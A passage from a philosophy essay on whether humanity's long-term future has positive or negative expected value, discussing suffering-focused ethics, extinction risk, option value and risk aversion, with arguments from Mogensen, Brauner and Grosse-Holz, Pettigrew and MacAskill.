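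Defenders of the total view often blame scope neglect, in which our feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. We may dismiss the combined value of 12 trillion lives because nobody can picture that many. This is a fair warning, but it also applies to 100 billion lives of agony. Other biases may push the other way, such as the evolved tendency to think life worth living and a reluctance to believe that having children might harm them.

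The alternative has implications at least as hard to accept. If no happiness can compensate for a single life of torture, then a galaxy of blissful people with one such life among them is worse than an empty one. A mediocre world might also be better than a near-perfect one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing such a life. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism, the view that we should simply minimise suffering, would favour painlessly killing everyone. Mogensen notes that, strictly, it would favour killing every being with welfare, since animals could suffer after humans were gone, but few people will find this easier to accept.

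So both sides have to accept something that looks terrible. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how hard it is to avoid the strong suffering-focused conclusion, while not endorsing it. The argument starts from two claims that many people would accept:

- Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than *any* number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives we add to a world, adding enough bad lives alongside them makes the world worse, even if each bad life is only just not worth living.

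It also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice don't change the ranking. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than *k* slightly bad lives. Repeating this comparison ten billion times would show that ten billion tortured lives are no worse than ten billion times *k* slightly bad lives. The first claim rules that out, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second claim, whatever good lives we add, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so it also outweighs the good lives.

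The conclusion is only slightly weaker if we deny that we can rank every pair of populations. It still follows that there is some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, that no amount of happiness can compensate for. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, so the future would contain ten billion such lives if just one person in 10¹⁸ had one.

A better response is to reject one of the two claims. The total view rejects the first, since enough slightly bad lives add up to something worse than ten billion lives of torture. That is counterintuitive, but surely less so than preferring an empty galaxy to a nearly perfect one. One could instead reject the second claim and hold that the best lives outweigh any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Mogensen shows how this could work if welfare has two dimensions, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning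 and one for more trivial goods. No amount of trivial discomfort could then outweigh a deeply good life. If most farmed and wild animals have lives that are only slightly bad, their numbers would no longer determine whether the world is good overall.

Thought experiments about a single victim give the strong view less support than they seem to. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong the city does to the child. He would not react the same way if the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness didn't depend on the child's misery, but rescuing the child would still destroy that happiness. Jamie Mayerfeld, who has written at length on the ethics of suffering, says his intuition stays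 the same in this kind of case.

Knutsson's argument about risk is easier to accept. It is acceptable to drive a little dangerously to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone else's pleasure more intense. This suggests that it is wrong to risk one person's extreme suffering for another's pure benefit, meaning a benefit that relieves nothing bad. Taking such a risk could be wrong even if the pleasure was worth more than the risk, so the argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the future's expected value is negative.

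### Near-misses and extremes

Two further asymmetries could make the future bad even if equal amounts of happiness and suffering count equally. The first is that good may be harder to produce than bad. Thomas Hurka (2010) contrasts a world of mindless pleasure with a world of pain, which suggests that pain alone can make a world very bad, while a very good world needs many ingredients.

Suppose an excellent future requires ten things to go right, each with an independent probability of 90%. The chance that they all do is about 35%. If an excellent future is worth +10 and any future where at least one goes wrong is worth −6, the expected value is about 3.5 − 3.9 = −0.4, even though each of the ten was very likely to go right.

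The result in this example depends mostly on the −6, however, and complexity alone doesn't justify that number. A lack of deep friendship or scientific discovery only brings a world's value closer to zero. To be well below zero, the world must also contain a lot of suffering, so the argument requires something like the neglected digital workers described above. The result is also sensitive to how good the best futures are. If an excellent future is worth +100, the expected value rises to about +31.

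The other asymmetry is in intensity. People tend to say that it would take many days of intense pleasure to make up for one day of the most intense pain. Evolution may explain this. One injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while one good meal improves them only slightly, so severe pain may have been more useful than extreme pleasure.

As Brauner and Grosse-Holz pointed out, such reasons need not apply to designed minds. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagines computer hardware designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and other hardware designed to produce the most pain. By default, Shulman expects the two to be equally efficient, "by symmetry". If so, we can infer little about what designed minds could feel from the imbalance between pain and pleasure in our own lives.

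Knutsson (2017) objects that it isn't clear what Shulman is comparing. We would have to decide what counts as a unit of pleasure and of pain before we could say which takes more energy to produce, just as we would with fear and pride. The comparison also leaves out how hard it would be to invent the hardware. Finally, equal efficiency is compatible with the worst pains being far more intense than the best pleasures, because a machine might produce the most pleasure per joule by giving a million beings mild enjoyment.

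The point about intensity matters a great deal to anyone who thinks extreme suffering is different in kind from milder suffering, and less on the total view, where only the sum counts. But Shulman's symmetry is a default assumption in the absence of evidence, and it applies only to minds that someone has carefully optimised. Wild animals would keep the feelings evolution gave them, and emulated humans might too.

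### Scoring the arguments

Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, has tried to weigh all these considerations together in an essay. It lists about twenty arguments, including historical progress, good intentions, threats and the complexity of value, and a spreadsheet scores each on how strongly it supports a positive or negative expected value. When Anthis combined the scores in various ways, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30% and almost never highly positive.

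These percentages describe how often different ways of combining subjective scores gave a particular kind of answer, so 70% doesn't mean that the future has a 70% chance of being bad. Adding a few more methods could change the percentages without anyone learning anything new about the future.

The answer can also depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose three arguments score +3 and one scores −8. Adding them gives +1. But if each extra point means that an argument is ten times as strong, the three favourable arguments total 3,000 and the unfavourable one counts for 100 million. The same evidence can also fit several categories. Factory farming, for example, could count as evidence of historical harm, of bad intentions and of the powerlessness of victims. Anthis divides such evidence between the categories by a rough sense of fit, and advises strong scepticism about all estimates of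 this kind.

The scores still help two people who fill in the same list see where they disagree, for example over threats or the value of happiness. Scoring also makes it harder to reach a confident conclusion from only two or three favourite arguments. But a list of scores cannot easily represent the view that no happiness compensates for torture. Anthis, who gives a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering equal weight, acknowledges that for anyone who gives suffering absolute priority, that priority arguably outweighs all the other arguments.

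## Whether preventing human extinction makes the future better

The value of preventing human extinction is the difference in value between a future with humans and one without them. If the universe would stay empty without us, anyone who expects the human future to be bad should therefore prefer extinction. But others might settle space in our place, and surviving humans might help beings who already exist. Work to prevent extinction also has effects besides keeping humanity alive.

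### Who else might settle space

If humans die out, another species may have time to develop technology, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Extraterrestrials might also reach our part of the universe. Or a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, might kill everyone and then settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such futures to be worse than ones in which humans settle space, because what we would value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain.

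Even if human settlement of the universe would be bad, our survival could be better than our extinction if others might settle it in our place and do worse. Let the value of human settlement be −H, where H is positive, and suppose that settlement by others would be x times as bad. If others settle with probability p after our extinction, and the universe otherwise stays empty, with a value of zero, then extinction has an expected value of −pxH. Survival is better than that only if x is greater than 1/p. If p is 0.4, for example, settlement by others would have to be more than 2.5 times as bad as settlement by humans.

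This condition favors survival because it assumes that the others would settle as much space as we would. A new species on Earth would probably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of its reach in the meantime. If the new species could settle only half as much space as we could, it would have to be more than five times as bad per unit of space.

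If humanity's future would be bad overall, preventing our extinction may not make the future better, even if other settlers would have worse values than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that these settlers would create less good for each unit of bad, but also less of both, since they would mostly care about things that don't matter to us. If a human future had 8 units of good and 12 of bad, it would be worth −4. If the others created half as much in total, with half as much good per unit of bad, their future would have 2.5 units of good and 7.5 of bad, so it would be worth −5. That is only 1.25 times as bad as ours. If the probability p that they would settle space after our extinction is 0.4, extinction would have an expected value of −2, which is better than −4.

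Nobody has good evidence about x, because we know of only one species that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and, to some degree, to animals. They have also built factory farms and committed genocide. Still, the possibility of other settlers should make every pessimist less favourable to extinction. It can make optimists more or less opposed to extinction, which would be less of a loss if the others would also create a good future.

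The condition is much easier to meet for misaligned AI. If an AI system caused our extinction and then settled space, p would be close to 1, so the condition would only require the AI's future to be worse than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would rank it worse, which makes AI safety the kind of extinction-risk reduction that pessimists have most reason to support. Their ranking seems right for most views, but it is less clear for someone who cares only about suffering, because an indifferent AI might create huge numbers of suffering workers but would not aim to spread wildlife or punish enemies, as humans might.

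### Suffering that already exists

Survival could also be good from a suffering-focused perspective if humans relieved more suffering than they caused. The philosopher David Pearce points out that only humans or their successors could end the cruelty of nature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz extend this idea to the rest of the universe, where we might one day discover beings, or other things, that matter morally. Their estimate of the balance, which uses the 40-to-1 ratio discussed earlier, rests on four assumptions:

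- There is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about on reflection.
- If it is, altruists will spend 25% of their resources on reducing what is bad about it.
- Altruists will control 40 times as many resources as people who want the opposite.
- A unit of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create.

Of the resources these two groups spend, about 2.5% creates suffering and about 5% (20% × 25% × 97.5%) relieves it, so humanity relieves about twice as much suffering as it creates. If the ratio of the two groups' spending is 10 to 1, the result reverses, because about 9% creates suffering and only 4.5% relieves it. The break-even ratio is 20 to 1.

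Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs wild guesses, and the ratio is not the only uncertain one. If the chance that the universe is already full of suffering were 10%, the suffering humans relieved and the suffering they added would cancel out even at a ratio of 40 to 1. The estimate also counts only the suffering that people create on purpose. It leaves out digital workers whom indifferent agents might neglect, and the suffering that well-meaning people might cause by spreading life to places where it goes badly. The possibility of relieving existing suffering is a reason to favour survival, but this estimate gives little reason to think it outweighs the suffering humans would add.

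### Leaving the decision to survivors

Someone unsure whether the future will be good might still want to keep humanity alive, because extinction is irreversible, while survivors could later choose not to settle space, or even to die out. Bostrom and MacAskill have made versions of this argument, which is based on option value.

The option to change course has value only if survivors are able and willing to use it. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, divides possible future civilisations by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. A civilisation wise and well coordinated enough to use the option would probably have a good future anyway. The futures pessimists fear most come from people who are powerful but unwise, or who cannot coordinate, and these people would not use it.

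Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the same conclusion, arguing that people who decided not to settle space for moral reasons would have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group from leaving. They illustrate the problem with made-up values for four equally likely cases, which differ in who controls the future and which moral view we would accept on reflection.

| Who controls the future | We would accept a suffering-focused view | We would accept a balanced view |
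|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agents | −100 | −5 |
| Good agents, without the option | −10 | +100 |
| Good agents, with the option | 0 | +100 |

The option to stay on Earth raises the average by 2.5, from −3.75 to −1.25, because good agents who accept a suffering-focused view would take it. The average still includes the −100 outcome, because indifferent agents would settle space regardless.

In a fuller model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of the option at 0.07 when the 90% range for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9. If the possible values followed a bell curve centred on zero with that range, a perfect decision-maker who could always turn down a bad future would gain about 0.22. The option could therefore decide the matter for someone whose estimate of the future's value is very close to zero. It is worth more to people who are mainly unsure which moral view is right,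 because wiser descendants could settle that question, and almost nothing to people who mainly fear that their descendants won't care.

### Fewer catastrophes and more cooperation

Any effort to reduce extinction risk will also have other effects. For example, a programme to stop engineered pandemics would also prevent pandemics that kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity, which are much more likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that such disasters could make the long-term future worse, because survivors might compete for scarce resources, develop dangerous technology in a hurry, or adopt harsher values. They roughly estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction.

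The effect of extinction-prevention work on lesser catastrophes matters most to pessimists, because it can give them a reason to support the work. Suppose the future is worth −1 if humanity avoids disaster, −1.2 if it recovers from a catastrophe and 0 if it dies out. A programme lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and the probability of a lesser catastrophe by 2 points. Preventing extinction lowers the expected value of the future by 0.001, but preventing lesser catastrophes raises it by 0.004, so the programme is good overall. If the programme lowered the probability of a lesser catastrophe by only 0.2 points, the gain would be 0.0004 and the programme would be bad overall.

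The result therefore depends on how often catastrophes lead to extinction. Rozendal thinks that a small group living on fish, stored food or mushrooms could survive the collapse of civilisation and eventually rebuild it. If so, most catastrophes would leave survivors, and the side effects would matter a lot. Brian Tomasik, who prioritises reducing suffering, came to doubt this for malicious biotechnology, because he thinks its chance of killing everyone is significant compared with its chance of only causing chaos. He stopped supporting work on extinction risks other than AI.

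It is also unclear whether recovery would leave the world with worse values. Paul Christiano expects a rebuilt civilisation to recover most of humanity's altruistic potential if people keep reflecting on morality. Someone who expects space settlement to be terrible might even see a catastrophe that delayed it as an improvement.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that work against extinction often promotes cooperation between countries, which should reduce the risk of wars and arms races. This is plausible for arms control or disease monitoring, but if cooperation is the main goal, working on it directly is probably better. Knutsson also warns that measures against one kind of disaster can increase the risk of another.

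### Risk aversion and extinction

People who are averse to risk might have reason to prefer extinction even if they expect the future to be good on balance. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to give humanity a long and happy future, while the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless extinction. Pettigrew assumes that the Happy Future Fund also slightly raises the chance of a long, miserable future, since it may make the future long without making it happy.

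| Future | Value | Probability now | Change from Happy Future Fund (ten-billionths) | Change from Quiet End Foundation (ten-billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹³ | Nearly 1 | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in a thousand | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

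The Happy Future Fund has by far the higher expected value. It raises the probability of the best outcome by three times as much as it raises the probability of the worst, for an expected gain of about two billion units.

Pettigrew then applies Buchak's theory. If its risk function raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, the extra chance of misery counts for 1.5 times its size. But adding three ten-billionths to a one-in-a-million chance of the best future increases that future's weight by only 0.0045 ten-billionths. On this weighting, the donation does far more harm than good, and the Quiet End Foundation ranks above both the Happy Future Fund and doing nothing. This result requires only moderate risk aversion. A birdwatcher with roughly this attitude would be indifferent between seeing 35 new species for certain and having an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

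The result depends heavily on the long happy future being so unlikely. If its probability were 50% instead of one in a million, and the donations had the same effects, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice even at the same level of risk aversion. So Pettigrew has shown that a positive expected value does not settle whether to prevent extinction, but not that every moderately cautious person should prefer extinction.

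Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously here, because their choice affects others. In one example, the leader of a roped group of eight hikers has to decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and she can't consult anyone. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. This suggests that we should give extra weight to the more cautious people our choices affect, who will probably include many future people.

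In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) offer a simpler explanation: the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also argue that deferring to future people's attitudes breaks down when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a couple could have a child now who would grow up cautious and be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. If they wait, they will have a different child, who is certain to be satisfied but will grow up loving risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk will favour having had the other one.

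Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a related problem with the principle that we should respect people's attitudes to risk. Following it seems to require asking how good a gamble is for each person, given that person's own attitude. But if someone will exist in only some of the outcomes, there is no fact about how good the whole gamble is for them. Whether future people exist depends on whether humanity goes extinct, so the principle gives no guidance about extinction.

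These are strong objections to making everyone choose cautiously, but they don't help someone who is already risk-averse. For that person, what matters more is Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's practical reply that working directly against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming could lower the chance of a miserable future without giving up the chance of a good one. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it makes happy or middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Trying to bring about extinction might also make a miserable future more likely. People are very unlikely to die out voluntarily, since everyone would have to stop having children. Other means, such as war or dangerous technology, could easily leave survivors in a worse world.

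Risk aversion can also count against keeping options open. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a 70% chance that our civilisation and one on another planet both become utopias, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. A risk-averse agent would rather have neither civilisation. If humanity waits, it has a 50% chance of being able to prevent the other civilisation from arising. But on Buchak's theory, with a function that squares probabilities, ending humanity now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting creates a chance to avoid the gamble the agent rejects. This is some reason to doubt the theory.

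In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the published version of the argument, Pettigrew (2024) takes no position on what to conclude from it. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of the argument's assumptions, such as the claim that only the value of outcomes matters.

### Why pessimists should not raise the risk

Doubting that preventing extinction is good is very different from trying to cause it, and even committed pessimists have strong reasons not to attempt it. An attempt would probably require violence against people alive now. It would also be more likely to cause a lesser catastrophe than to kill everyone, and the survivors might end up with the cruel, unstable future that pessimists most want to avoid.

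Trying to cause human extinction would discredit the aim of reducing suffering, perhaps for a very long time. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and people with unusual values have good reason to cooperate with the majority, who could otherwise obstruct them. The case that the future's expected value is negative also depends on disputed ethics and very uncertain forecasts, while almost every moral tradition condemns mass killing. Pessimists can instead work to make future suffering less likely, which many optimists would also support.

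### Surviving and flourishing

The essay series *Better Futures* starts from a much more hopeful outlook, but a model in it (MacAskill 2025) also makes improving the future the priority. The model multiplies the probability that we survive by the value of the future if we do, measured as a percentage of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve. Survival here means avoiding any near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or permanent loss of control to AI.

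MacAskill thinks that our chance of surviving is above 80%, but that the future we should expect if we survive is less than 10% as good as it could be. If those figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the future's expected value is 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%. Raising the expected value of a future in which we survive to 12.5% would have the same effect, since 80% of 12.5% is also 10%.

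MacAskill also argues that the worlds we save may be worse than average. A world that comes close to destroying itself is more likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be less valuable if it survives. On the other hand, improving the distant future may be much harder than preventing a particular disaster. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against trying to improve the distant future, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

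If the second factor is negative, however, the model implies that work on survival does harm. For example, if the future after survival is worth −0.1, raising the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the total from −0.08 to −0.09. Work on the quality of the future still does good in this case.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays together, set aside negative futures to focus on making good futures better, though they don't regard negative futures as negligible. MacAskill thinks suffering should count for perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness, but expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. Critics have objected to the omission of negative futures. The essays discuss people redesigning themselves and their descendants, and evolutionary pressure on what people believe. One critic argued that if such forces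 could make our successors very different from us, we should expect the future's value to be close to zero on average, and it could easily turn out to be negative.

The model also assigns roughly zero value to a future without humans, which leaves out the other settlers. Suppose the human future is worth −0.1, and that without humans, other settlers would arrive with probability 0.4 and create a future three times as bad. A future without humans would then be worth −0.12. Raising the chance of human survival from 0.8 to 0.9 would improve the total expected value slightly, from −0.104 to −0.102. Leaving that chance at 0.8 and improving the human future to −0.09 would bring the total to −0.096, a gain four times as large.
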